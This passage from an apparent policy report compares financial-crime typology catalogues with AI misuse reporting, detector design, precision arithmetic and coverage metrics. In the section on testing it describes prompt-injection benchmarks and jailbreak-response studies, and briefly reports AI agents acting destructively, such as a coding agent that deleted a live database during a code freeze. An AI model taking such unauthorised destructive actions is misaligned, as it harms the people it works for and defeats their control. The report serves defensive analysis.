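Parts of this already exist. FINTRAC's extortion bulletin has a reference number, FINTRAC-2026-SB002, which a bank can cite in its own records. Colter and colleagues based MITRE's incident reports on STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information that security software can read. MITRE publishes ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques, in the same format, so a company can load the catalogue and a shared incident into one system.

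Linking the identifiers across the tiers would make feedback much easier. Suppose the third restricted indicator for pattern 17 is numbered 17.3. A bank could report that 17.3 produced 200 alerts last month, of which four led to confirmed cases. The editor would learn that 2% of the alerts were correct, without receiving any customer's name. Anyone who intercepted the message would learn very little about the indicator.

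The evidence level matters most when people disagree about whether a problem is real. Colter and colleagues describe a weakness in Ray, a program companies use to run AI work across many computers. One of its functions did not check whether a user had permission to start a job. Security scans left it out because of a dispute over whether this was a flaw or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and the hijacked computing time cost users an estimated sum close to $1 billion. An entry marked "disputed, but used in real attacks" would have given companies a reason to check for it without waiting for the dispute to end.

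Restricted indicators need both an expiry date, when recipients should stop using them, and a publication date, because the best time for each may differ. Without a publication date, indicators tend to stay secret permanently by default. An editor could publish them after, say, six months unless a recipient gives a specific reason to wait.

### Privacy

Sharing case data between organisations means sharing facts about people, some of them innocent. Financial law deals with much of this by sending the data through a public agency. In Canada that agency is FINTRAC, which applies its legal test before it passes anything to police. FINTRAC also warns banks not to reveal, with the intent to prejudice a criminal investigation, that they have filed a suspicious transaction report or what it contains.

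AI developers have no comparable agency to receive details of ordinary misuse, because the new reporting laws cover only a few serious kinds of event. A developer that finds a scammer therefore has to decide for itself what it can lawfully tell a bank or another developer. This may be harder for a developer than for a bank, since a transcript can include a victim's health problems or family quarrels as well as payments. Often the developer can avoid sending the transcript, since the scammer's payment details might be enough for a bank to act.

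### Liability

A company may also worry that a customer will sue it for sharing information, particularly if its suspicion turns out to be wrong. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, American banks that register with FinCEN and meet the conditions can exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being liable for the disclosure.

The closest equivalent for AI companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share information about cyber threats and ways to defend against them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Act also provides confidentiality and some protection from regulators. The Act would probably cover the address of a server that attacks AI systems, but probably not the script of a romance scam or an account of an agent that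 deleted files by mistake, because neither involves a threat to computer security in the usual sense.

Even the existing protection may not last. Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and has since revived it through short extensions, with further gaps between them. It will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to plan a long-term exchange, because the law may stop protecting them within days.

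The protection also depends on how a company shares the information. Gold Eagle sends some reports through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) advises companies not to assume that this counts as sharing with the federal government. The charter of a new federal council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure omits the liability protections that executives valued most in the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

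### Competition law

Competitors who meet to exchange information can break competition law if they discuss prices or product plans. In AI, it is not always obvious which discussions are allowed. Companies can discuss how to block a jailbreak, but if they all agree to delay a popular feature because it is hard to secure, a regulator might treat that as an agreement to restrict competition.

The 2015 Act includes an antitrust exemption, but it too is limited to cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum has had to cover the rest by contract. It spent about a year working out the scope of sharing with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The list of permitted uses makes it easier to show that the exchange serves safety, but a private contract can't stop a regulator from investigating or a third party from suing. Having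 a neutral organisation hold the data, as competing banks did with MITRE's fraud framework, can also reduce the risk because companies don't have to see everything their rivals submit.

### Commercial reluctance

Legal protection does not give a company a reason to share. A developer that reports a weakness may help its rivals, embarrass itself and attract a regulator's attention. Gold Eagle faces the same problem. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to submit what they find.

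The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme does not trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies will otherwise share less. This is reasonable for near misses and early warnings, which might never come to light if each led to an official inquiry. Applying the same rule to serious incidents would be a mistake, because a company could then disclose one privately to its competitors and treat the matter as closed. The duty to report should depend on what happened, whether or not the company has also told the Forum.

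Reciprocity gives companies a more positive reason to take part. MITRE considers organisations for membership once they have submitted an incident, so a company that contributes may get other companies' data in return. But a company with no incidents to report, or no staff to look for them, may find it harder to join.

### Developers left outside

Small developers are the most likely to miss a restricted warning. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models. A ten-person firm that adapts an open-weight model for a dating app is unlikely to be among the first to receive warnings, even though a romance scammer banned from ChatGPT might well try its app next.

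Canada's public bulletin serves this purpose in finance, since a small currency exchange that never saw a TIP sheet can still read it. The Forum could similarly publish a general version of each shared pattern after a fixed period. Small firms would also need help using it. An existing ISAC or a cloud company that hosts their models could receive the restricted indicators and run the checks for them without showing them the thresholds.

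## How a catalogue entry becomes a working detector

A bank has to turn a catalogue entry into something its software can check, and an AI company has to do the same with a description of misuse. Each step in this process involves choices that can weaken the detector. An organisation that records these choices can later find out why a detector missed a case and which detectors to change when an editor revises the entry.

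### From a published typology to an alert

*Typological Risk Traceability* (Coppin, 2025), published by Griffith University in Australia, describes eight layers that connect a published typology to a bank's monitoring system. Coppin, a consultant, illustrates them with phoenixing, in which a company's owners deliberately close it to avoid paying its taxes and what it owes its employees, then carry on the same business through a new company.

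| Layer | In the phoenixing example |
|---|---|
| Source | AUSTRAC |
| Publication | A 2019 list of phoenixing indicators for labour hire and payroll services |
| Indicators | Frequent changes of director; new companies with names like those of closed ones; several companies paying the same employees |
| Typology | Corporate phoenixing |
| Sub-typology | Repeatedly replacing a payroll company, or reusing a closed company's identity |
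| Risk assessment | High relevance for a bank with payroll or labour hire clients |
| Rule | One person is the sole director of three or more companies |
| Scenario | A customer meets several such rules within a set period |

The bank uses its risk assessment to decide whether a typology needs a detector. A digital bank with no business accounts could reasonably leave out phoenixing, as long as it records the reason and reviews the decision from time to time. Other risks may be too serious to leave to monitoring, which normally happens after the money has moved. In those cases the bank would do better to restrict the product or turn away certain customers.

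Coppin distinguishes a rule, which tests for one indicator, from a scenario, which combines several. A rule might flag anyone who is the sole director of several companies. But a family with three restaurants might well have one person as sole director of all three companies, so an alert from that rule alone would probably waste an analyst's time. It would also leave the analyst guessing which crime to look for. If the rule raises an alert only as part of a scenario, the analyst sees the case when the same person has also closed a company and moved its employees to a new one with a similar name.

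A bank can write a scenario as a set of conditions that must all be met or as a score. Suppose it gives three points for the sole director, four for the similar name and five for the shared employees, and sets the threshold at seven. Any two of these are then enough to trigger the scenario. A gang that appoints a different director each time would still trigger it through the other two, but would escape if the bank required all three.

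When a customer meets the conditions, the system records a detection event. An alert is the piece of work an analyst receives. Coppin keeps the two separate so that a bank can combine or rank several events about one customer before anyone has to open a case.

The bank keeps a register that links typologies, indicators, scenarios and rules. A change in someone's cash deposits can point to money laundering or to tax evasion, so the register has to let one indicator belong to several typologies. If AUSTRAC revised an indicator, the bank could look up every rule and scenario that used it. It could also use the register to find rules that nobody can explain. Coppin describes most monitoring systems as a patchwork of inherited rules, suppliers' defaults and responses to regulators' findings.

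Regulators expect banks to be able to show this trail, and poor risk assessments and controls can lead to large penalties. In July 2023, Australia's Federal Court ordered two Crown casinos to pay A$450 million after finding that Crown had not based its anti-money-laundering programmes on appropriate risk assessments and lacked adequate controls. But Coppin warns that a complete trail does not make detection effective, and presents the model as a design, without testing how much it helps.

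### From a misuse report to a classifier

An AI company can turn catalogue entries into detectors in the same way, although its detectors look different. For example, Anthropic used the results of Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts to change its safeguards.

The source here is Anthropic, and the publication is the study. The pattern is the use of Claude for live work inside a network that an attacker has already broken into, such as lateral movement between its computers. The indicators are requests for help with particular techniques. Five of these techniques were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the whole group: logging in to other machines remotely, using stolen accounts, extracting stored passwords, packing up collected data, and planting web shells, which are hidden pages that let an attacker run commands on a server.

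Some facts about the accounts would make poor indicators of misuse. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but so many honest programmers use it that using it is only weak evidence of misuse. Accounts that used only the chatbot were also about as risky as those that used only the coding agent.

The closest thing to a bank's rule is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "ordinary programming" and "help with a break-in". Another option is a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour that the study linked to high risk.

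A review of the whole account is the counterpart of a scenario. Anthropic's risk score for an account draws on the classifiers, threat intelligence, and the account's activity in the chatbot, the coding agent and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. An account review can find misuse whose individual requests look harmless, as they did with the fraudulent dating apps.

Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. If someone builds working malware with Claude's help but nobody has found a victim, a formula that multiplies by impact gives a risk of zero, while Anthropic's still gives a high score for the actor's intent and the model's contribution. Conversely, an inexperienced user can create a dangerous program by accident, with no harmful intent. The score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve,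 but it has the disadvantage of not predicting whether an attack would succeed.

The response to a detection also varies. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can continue riskier work that both attackers and defenders do by going through a verification programme. An automatic block has to be right more often than a flag for human review, because nobody checks the block before it takes effect.

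Classifiers are harder to trace back to a catalogue entry than rules are. A bank's staff can read a rule and see which indicator it tests. A classifier learns from examples, so its developer would have to record which examples came from which entry, which version of the classifier learned from them, and what score triggers an alert. Some detectors may have no matching entry. For example, the signals that Anthropic is developing for autonomous attacks had no ATT&CK identifier at the time of the study. A provisional number in the company's own register would keep them traceable until MITRE provides an identifier.

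The three- to five-fold difference in the study does not show how well the five techniques would distinguish attackers from Claude's other users, because Anthropic had banned every account in the comparison. Network administrators also need help with remote logins, so to judge a detector, a company also has to know how often innocent accounts show the same signs.

### What an indicator is worth

A likelihood ratio is the share of malicious accounts that show an indicator divided by the share of innocent accounts that show it. Suppose one account in 1,000 is running a romance scam, and an indicator appears in 60% of the scam accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. The ratio is 60, which seems like very strong evidence.

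But innocent accounts are so common that they still make up most of the flagged accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 are malicious. The indicator flags 60 of these and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones, so only about 5.7% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

The general calculation uses odds, which compare the number of malicious accounts with the number of innocent ones:

odds after seeing the indicator = odds before × likelihood ratio

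The odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 60 gives 60 to 999, or about 5.7% again. If a second, independent indicator has a ratio of 10, the odds for an account with both are 600 to 999, or about 38%.

The table shows what this means for the people reviewing the accounts. It assumes the second indicator appears in 50% of malicious accounts and 5% of innocent ones.

| What the company flags | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share that are malicious |
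|---|---|---|---|
| First indicator | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| Both indicators, if independent | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| First indicator, after scammers adapt | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
| Both indicators, after scammers adapt | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| Both indicators, if they overlap in innocent accounts | 30 | 400 | 7.0% |

Requiring both indicators raises precision from 5.7% to 38% but lowers recall from 60% to 30%. If each review takes 20 minutes, staff would need about 353 hours to find 60 scammers with the first indicator alone, and about 27 hours to find 30 with both. A company with few reviewers would probably require both, while one that could check accounts quickly might use the first alone to catch more scammers.

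When scammers learn to avoid the first indicator, so that it appears in only 10% of their accounts, its ratio falls from 60 to 10 and its precision to about 1%. The company might not notice, because the number of flagged accounts drops only from 1,059 to 1,009, even though the number of scammers among them falls by five-sixths. A company should therefore track how many alerts turn out to be correct, as well as the total number of alerts.

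The share of malicious accounts in the group being checked matters as much as the indicator. If another platform sends a company a list of suspicious accounts and one in 20 is malicious, about 76% of the accounts the original indicator flags on that list would be malicious. This is one reason a tip like the one OpenAI received from WhatsApp can be so useful.

The same arithmetic can help set the points in a scenario. If each indicator is worth the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. With base-10 logarithms, a ratio of 10 is worth 1 point and a ratio of 60 about 1.8. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an account needs about 3 points for an even chance of being malicious, and the two indicators together are worth about 2.8.

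### When indicators overlap

Multiplying the ratios works only if the indicators are independent within each group. Among innocent accounts, and separately among malicious ones, having the first indicator must not make the second more likely. Real indicators often aren't independent, because one honest activity can produce both.

Suppose the first indicator is writing love letters under several invented names, and the second is writing instructions to keep a relationship secret. A romance novelist could easily do both. If 40% of the innocent accounts with the first indicator also have the second, the pair flags about 400 innocent accounts instead of 50. Its precision is then about 7%, barely better than the first indicator alone, but a company that multiplied the ratios would still believe it was 38%.

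Overlap can also help. If the pair were common among scammers but appeared together in only ten innocent accounts, 75% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. Instead of guessing, the company can count how often the two appear together in known scam accounts and in a random sample of ordinary ones.

Coppin's case for scenarios is that several indicators together are more likely to point to a crime, which is true if each one adds something new. But "many deposits", "many small deposits" and "many deposits under $10,000" are nearly the same indicator.

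Few catalogues publish the figures needed for these calculations. FINTRAC's 2021 analysis of trafficking included no comparison with ordinary customers, so it couldn't show what share of innocent accounts show an indicator. That share is the most important figure for a company to get right. If it were 2% instead of 1% in the first example, precision would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%.

### Why coverage misleads

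Defenders often judge their detectors by coverage, the share of catalogued techniques for which they have at least one detector. Security teams usually show it as a heatmap of ATT&CK, with covered techniques in green and the others in red. A green cell may mean only that someone tagged a detection rule with the technique's number.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, compares detection rules from three commercial suppliers, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with Sigma, a set of rules contributed by volunteers. It examines whether a product can cover every ATT&CK technique, and whether products that detect the same attack claim to cover the same technique. If two products catch the same malware but label it differently, a buyer who compares their coverage heatmaps will see a gap that does not exist. The paper also looks at techniques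 that have no rules, because a missing rule may be an oversight, or the behaviour may be one that no sensible rule could detect.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a more detailed measure from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. It divides each technique into implementations, the distinct ways of carrying it out. For instance, an intruder can make a Windows computer run a program at a set time by using PowerShell, changing the system's registry directly, running the schtasks command, or supplying a file that defines the task. These all belong to one ATT&CK technique but leave different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations, a team whose rules detect two has an implementation coverage of 2 out of 8, and a team whose rules detect seven has 7 out of 8, though both would have a green cell for that technique.

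Feffer also distinguishes a detector's robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, from its precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular file name may be very precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. A rule that looks for any new scheduled task is harder to avoid but less precise, because ordinary software creates such tasks all the time.

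Two 2026 case studies by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense showed how a heatmap can hide these differences. One examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs and found that their ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or good the coverage was. The other was the study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies have linked to the Chinese state. Windows rules with high technique coverage missed some implementations, and could also be easy to evade or prone to false alarms.

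These studies cover Windows detection, so a team might fill some of the gaps with tools that watch its network or cloud accounts. The new measure also depends on its own catalogue. MITRE used a language model to help build the list of implementations from ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a collection of small attack tests. A score of 8 out of 8 would cover every implementation on the list, but an attacker might be able to use others.

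AI companies could measure their classifiers in a similar way. Suppose a company divides the romance scam into the ping, zing and sting, and its users work in four languages, which makes 12 combinations of stage and language. A classifier that detects only the sting, and only in English and Spanish, covers two of them. The company could truthfully say that it has a detector for romance scams, although the detector would miss most of the early messages and any scam in Indonesian.

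### Techniques that look innocent

Covering every technique in the catalogue would be a poor goal even if a team could do it. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique ambiguous when the usual observable data cannot show whether the person meant harm. Honest and malicious people presumably use such a technique at similar rates (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so a rule for it would increase measured coverage but mostly flag honest people.

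They recommend adding context, such as what happened before and after the action. A remote login at midnight may mean little, but one that follows a stolen password and precedes a large download deserves attention. This is close to Coppin's idea of a scenario.

The context has to come from logs, and collecting every log is expensive. Cunningham and Feffer therefore look for the smallest set that can still separate attacks from normal work. They score each kind of log on six qualities: how detailed it is, how much volume it generates, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, how many implementations it reveals, and how much it shows about intent. They leave cost out of the score because it differs between teams. A cheap log that arrives a day late might be good enough for investigating fraud but useless for stopping an intruder who finishes within hours.

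### Rules that no longer work

A properly designed and tested detector can also stop working later. If a bank changed its transaction code for cash deposits, a rule for detecting funnel accounts might never match another transaction, but the bank's records would still list the rule as active.

Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on a study of this problem by Conifers, a security company. Conifers assessed 14,652 detections among its customers and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention. They fell into five groups:

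- rules with faulty logic, such as a condition that can never be true
- rules that depend on data that has stopped arriving or changed format
- rules that search the wrong table
- duplicates that add alerts without adding coverage
- rules that produce so many false alarms that analysts learn to ignore them.

The 47% is not the share of rules that would miss an attack, because a duplicate or noisy rule may still detect one. Conifers also has a commercial interest in the problem, and argues that closing the gaps requires AI that automatically turns threat intelligence into detections. But the five kinds of failure are plausible, and a cell can be green despite any of them.

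MITRE's new measure might not reveal them either, because its calculator works from the text of the rules and a good score cannot show that the right logs are arriving. A team has to run a harmless version of the technique to see whether an alert reaches an analyst, and should repeat the test whenever the software supplying the data changes.

Teams can't fix some faults because suppliers of email, cloud and endpoint tools include their own detectors, which customers usually can't inspect or edit. If one of these detectors raises too many false alarms, the customer can either put up with them or suppress the detector and risk missing real threats. A small company that relies on an AI developer's built-in safeguards may be in the same position.

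Many known threats never get a detector. Conifers found that organisations had detections, searches or other visibility for an average of 63% of the threats their own intelligence had identified as relevant. It blames the gap on the slow manual work of turning reports into rules. A better catalogue entry would help with the remaining 37% only if someone had time to turn it into a rule.

### Using a catalogue to check the tests

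Developers also test AI systems for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. A catalogue of past incidents can show which kinds of failure those tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues showed this by comparing their Agent Incident Registry with a set of tests called InjecAgent.

InjecAgent measures whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 ordinary tools with each of 62 attacks, so they are less varied than the total suggests. In every case, the user asks the agent to do something harmless, and the tool returns a result that contains the attacker's instruction.

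Kumar and colleagues sorted the cases by attack surface, the part of a system where the problem occurs. The registry has 12 surfaces, and InjecAgent's cases fell into only three: 434 cases resembled office assistants, 434 resembled agents that use a web browser, and 186 resembled coding agents. The nine surfaces with no cases include add-ons, stored memories and systems of several agents, so a developer would learn little from a perfect InjecAgent score about a poisoned skill like OpenClaw's or agents that cooperate as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

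The result depends on how Kumar and colleagues mapped the cases. InjecAgent runs its cases in a generic test agent, and they matched its tools to the kinds of product those tools most resemble. Read more literally, all 1,054 cases would belong to one surface, the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. Under either mapping, most surfaces have no cases.

The larger gap is that every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker, while the registry's 92 safety failures had none. In some of those failures, agents ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish.

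Only some of the 92 cases are a fair comparison for InjecAgent, which tests agents built on language models. In 44 of them, the system that acted did not use generative AI, and most or all of these systems were physical machines. Another ten did not involve an agent's own action. That leaves 38 cases in which a generative AI system acted and went wrong without an attacker, and 34 of those caused harm. The gap in InjecAgent's coverage is therefore smaller than 92 cases, but it has no test cases for failures without an attacker.

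InjecAgent is designed to test agents against hidden instructions, so a good score should not be treated as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Combining it with other security tests may not solve this problem. For example, AgentDojo checks whether an attack has changed the agent's working environment, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, but neither tests for damage that an agent causes by itself during ordinary work.

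Kumar and colleagues suggest covering such failures by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its ability to recover from mistakes, without adding hostile text. A catalogue entry can supply the starting point. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A developer could build a dummy database, announce a freeze, give the agent an ordinary fault to investigate, and check whether it tries to change the data. Other versions of the test could add broader permissions, a failed backup or a misleading error message.

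The same entry could also lead to a detector, such as a check that blocks any command to delete live data until a person approves it. The check has to run before the command does, because an alert sent after a database is deleted would come too late to save it. A bank's monitoring, by contrast, can report a suspicious payment after it has been made.

The registry's counts depend on what people chose to publish, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using them to set testing priorities. A developer whose agent can delete files has good reason to write many more tests for accidental damage than one whose agent can only search the web.

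## Evidence that catalogued patterns improve detection

A catalogue could lead defenders to report more suspected cases, help them find more of the real ones, or reduce the harm that criminals and faulty AI systems do. Suppose a bank files twice as many reports on funnel accounts after reading an advisory. Its detection has improved only if it finds more real couriers without a matching rise in false alarms. Even then, the drug-trafficking group they work for may lose nothing, because the police may not act on the reports or the group may switch banks.

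### More reports: Canada's Project Protect

Canada's campaign against trafficking for sexual exploitation has some of the clearest figures on reporting. It grew out of a Toronto conference in December 2015, where a Bank of Montreal executive publicly promised to help. According to FINTRAC, businesses filed nearly 2,000 related suspicious transaction reports in 2016, 350% more than the year before. This implies about 440 reports in 2015. In 2017, businesses filed more than 4,200 before the year ended.

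FINTRAC also passed more intelligence to the police. It made 19 disclosures about trafficking in 2015 and 270 between January 2016 and November 2017, about seven times as many per month. In 2015, 47% of the disclosures responded to information the police had volunteered. From 2016, 90% were proactive, meaning they pointed to possible cases the police might not have known about.

FINTRAC published its list of 39 indicators on 15 December 2016, about two weeks before the year ended, so the public alert cannot explain most of the 350% rise. The banks that helped to develop the indicators may have started using them earlier. Bank staff may also have paid more attention to trafficking because senior colleagues had made it a priority. Once the project had a name, staff could also put that name on reports they would previously have filed as general suspicions, which would raise the count even if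 nobody identified any more traffickers.

The figures for 2017 are better evidence of the alert's effect, since by then every reporting business could read it. But the campaign was also becoming better known, suspicious transaction reports of all kinds were increasing, and nobody compared banks that used the indicators with banks that did not. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a FINTRAC witness said only that much of the general increase "may" be due to indicators from partnerships like this one.

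The ratio of reports to disclosures gives a rough check on whether banks were just lowering their standards. In 2015, FINTRAC received about 23 trafficking reports for every disclosure it made. From January 2016 to November 2017, it received about 6,200 reports and made 270 disclosures, again about 23 to one. If banks had been sending many more weak reports, the ratio should have risen. The check is crude because disclosures also draw on other kinds of transaction report, and FINTRAC was itself giving trafficking more attention.

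The higher level of activity has lasted. FINTRAC made 979 disclosures in the project's first five years, or nearly 200 a year, according to a Canadian Press story on CJME. In 2024–25 it made 316, which named 538 subjects and supported 26 large investigations (FINTRAC, 2026). The 2024–25 total is not directly comparable because the project has also covered forced labour since 2023–24.

### Whether more reports mean less crime

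In *Follow the Money*, three law students at the University of British Columbia evaluated the role of Canadian banks in fighting trafficking (Chaudhry, Pacaide and Wiebe, 2020). They reviewed policies, statistics and court decisions and interviewed experts, focusing on the five largest banks and several credit unions. They concluded that Project Protect had increased the volume and quality of the financial information that reached the police. They also found that FINTRAC did not always turn banks' reports into disclosures quickly, which can damage a case when investigators have limited time to gather evidence.

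Interviews are a good way to find such bottlenecks, but they cannot show how many traffickers the police would have missed without the indicators. Court records do not settle this either. Canadian courts dealt with about 172 adult cases in which trafficking was the most serious offence, and 62% ended without a trial verdict because the charges were stayed, withdrawn, discharged or dismissed. Those cases go back more than a decade, so many are unrelated to Project Protect.

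Convictions also depend on much besides detection. Canadian prosecutors had to show that a victim was exploited, which depended largely on the victim's fear, and some victims were reluctant to come forward. Chaudhry and colleagues want prosecutors to use bank records to support the victim's testimony. If more prosecutors did so, convictions could rise even if banks detected the same number of traffickers.

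The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, is much less positive about monitoring in general. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* argues that banks file ever more reports, but no reliable evidence shows a proportionate increase in highly useful intelligence or a material fall in money laundering. It puts much of the blame on what supervisors expect. Banks have to show that they cover a growing list of red flags and typologies, even when their own data show that some almost never lead to anything. They also file "defensive" reports, because they risk penalties for failing to report but seldom for reporting too much.

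The banks pay for this monitoring, so they have an interest in doing less of it. The number of useful reports can also rise without a "proportionate" increase. Suppose banks used to file 1,000 reports, of which 100 were useful, and now file 2,000, of which 150 are useful. The useful share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%, but the police have 50 more leads. Whether those leads are worth the other 950 new reports depends on how long it takes to deal with a useless report and how serious the extra cases are.

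The evidence may also be missing because banks often do not learn what happened to their reports. The Wolfsberg Group considers direct feedback from the authorities the best measure of a report's value. It also suggests that banks review cases that their staff spotted but their software missed. Unlike coverage or the number of reports, these reviews would show a bank which real cases its detectors fail to find.

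Project Protect could be worthwhile even if the Wolfsberg Group is right about the system as a whole. It dealt with one crime in one country, with banks and police working on the same list. That is very different from a bank having to cover hundreds of red flags without knowing which ones its authorities care about.

### Project Hertha

To measure detection, researchers need to know which accounts are criminal, and in real banking data they mostly don't. Europol has estimated that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money. Project Hertha (2025), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England, avoided this problem by simulating a payment system. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* gives the results.

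The team generated 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks, with 308 million transactions over one year. It trained the generator on anonymised bank data and checked the output against British payment statistics. It then added 2,000 money laundering schemes that followed ten typologies. About 1% of the accounts in the training data took part in financial crime.

The team trained the models on labelled examples of seven typologies from the first nine months of the year and tested them on the last three months. The training data included no labelled examples of the other three typologies. Each model could flag only the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, so it could not improve its results by raising more alerts. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would find about 1% of the illicit ones.

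| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit accounts found, known typologies | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Illicit accounts found, new typologies | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Average precision, known typologies | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average precision, new typologies | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each bank has detailed data on its own customers but none on other banks' customers. The payment system's operator sees transfers between all the banks, but in the simulation it knew only each transfer's time, amount and purpose, and codes for the sender and receiver. In the pooled version, the operator gave the banks a risk score for each account, and the banks' models learned when to rely on it. Pooling helped most with schemes that spread across many accounts at several banks. The BIS reports a 26% gain on new typologies, which is the relative improvement from 33% to 41%.

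Average precision measures how well a model ranks illicit accounts above honest ones, regardless of how many alerts the bank chooses. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, the industry considers anything above 0.30 high for this kind of task. The banks' models scored 0.52 on known typologies but only 0.12 on new ones, a much steeper drop than the one from 52% to 33%. An analyst looking for the new schemes would have to check many more honest customers. Part of the drop may have occurred because average precision tends to fall when there are fewer illicit accounts to find, and the three new typologies probably involve fewer of these accounts than the seven known ones.

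The most direct evidence on catalogues comes from the payment system's data. The team compared a model trained on the seven known typologies with an anomaly detector, which flags unusual activity without using any examples of crime. The trained model found 31% of the accounts in the three new typologies, compared with 5% for the anomaly detector. Between 92% and 95% of the anomaly detector's alerts were false. Plenty of honest behaviour is also unusual. For example, an anomaly detector would probably flag someone who sells a car, moves abroad and empties their account.

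### How new the new typologies were

The gap between 31% and 5% suggests that knowing some laundering methods helps a bank find others. How far this holds outside the simulation depends on how the team designed the simulated criminals.

The team based the schemes on published reports, academic work and experts' advice, so the simulated launderers behaved as the literature describes. A model trained on seven published methods had to find three other published methods. Real criminals may use methods that nobody has written up, and some adapt when banks get better at catching them. The simulation also had no business accounts, so it could not have included the produce company in the funnel account example.

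The withheld typologies also resembled the known ones. Typology 9 has the same network shape as typology 3, which the team calls a "stack". It also shares warning signs with other known typologies, including money that moves on quickly, new accounts that suddenly change their behaviour, and activity in risky countries. Typology 8 involves large cash deposits, as typology 4 does, and typology 10 involves large sums moving between the same people, as typology 6 does. An editor might well class these schemes as subtypes or new combinations of the first seven, so the 31% is weak evidence about a completely new pattern.

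The three withheld typologies may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than novelty. Average precision for individual typologies ranged from almost zero to more than 90%, so withholding a different three could have produced very different results. The drop from 52% to 33% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much novelty hurts detection.

A second model, trained on all ten typologies and tested on the same three, would help show whether the original missed accounts because it had not been trained on those typologies or because the schemes are hard to spot. If the second model found 50% of the accounts, compared with the original's 33%, having those typologies in the catalogue would have raised detection by 17 percentage points. If it found 34%, the difficulty would lie in the schemes themselves. The BIS does not report this comparison. Withholding each typology in turn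 would also help, because the result would no longer depend on which three were chosen.

The models learned from labelled accounts, not written descriptions. A bank with a typologies report but no confirmed cases would need to write rules or generate artificial examples from the report, and might do worse. Hertha is therefore more direct evidence for collecting confirmed cases and telling banks which alerts were right than for publishing more reports.

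The choice of model also mattered. A deep learning model raised average precision for new typologies from 0.10 to 0.23 on the payment system's data, and from 0.15 to 0.24 in the pooled version. Pooling had raised the banks' figure only from 0.12 to 0.15, so a bank worried about new typologies might gain more from a better model than from pooling data.

### Updating AI detectors with new attacks

AI researchers can test this more directly, because they can collect attacks and control which ones a detector has seen. Most of their tests concern jailbreaks.

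In an early study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender could learn from one successful attack for each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the researchers used these to update a classifier that screens users' prompts. On average across three AI models, the success rate of attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. When the researchers altered the strategies to imitate an attacker's next move, the success rate still fell by a factor of more than 15.

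The researchers set the classifier's threshold to avoid refusing many more ordinary requests, so the improvement did not come from blocking requests indiscriminately. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the classifier did. The altered attacks were still variants of strategies the defender had seen, so the study does not show that one example protects against a new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues also assumed that somebody would recognise the first successful attack afterwards, which is often the hard part.

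*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests, a detector updated every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with 95.8% for one that was never updated.

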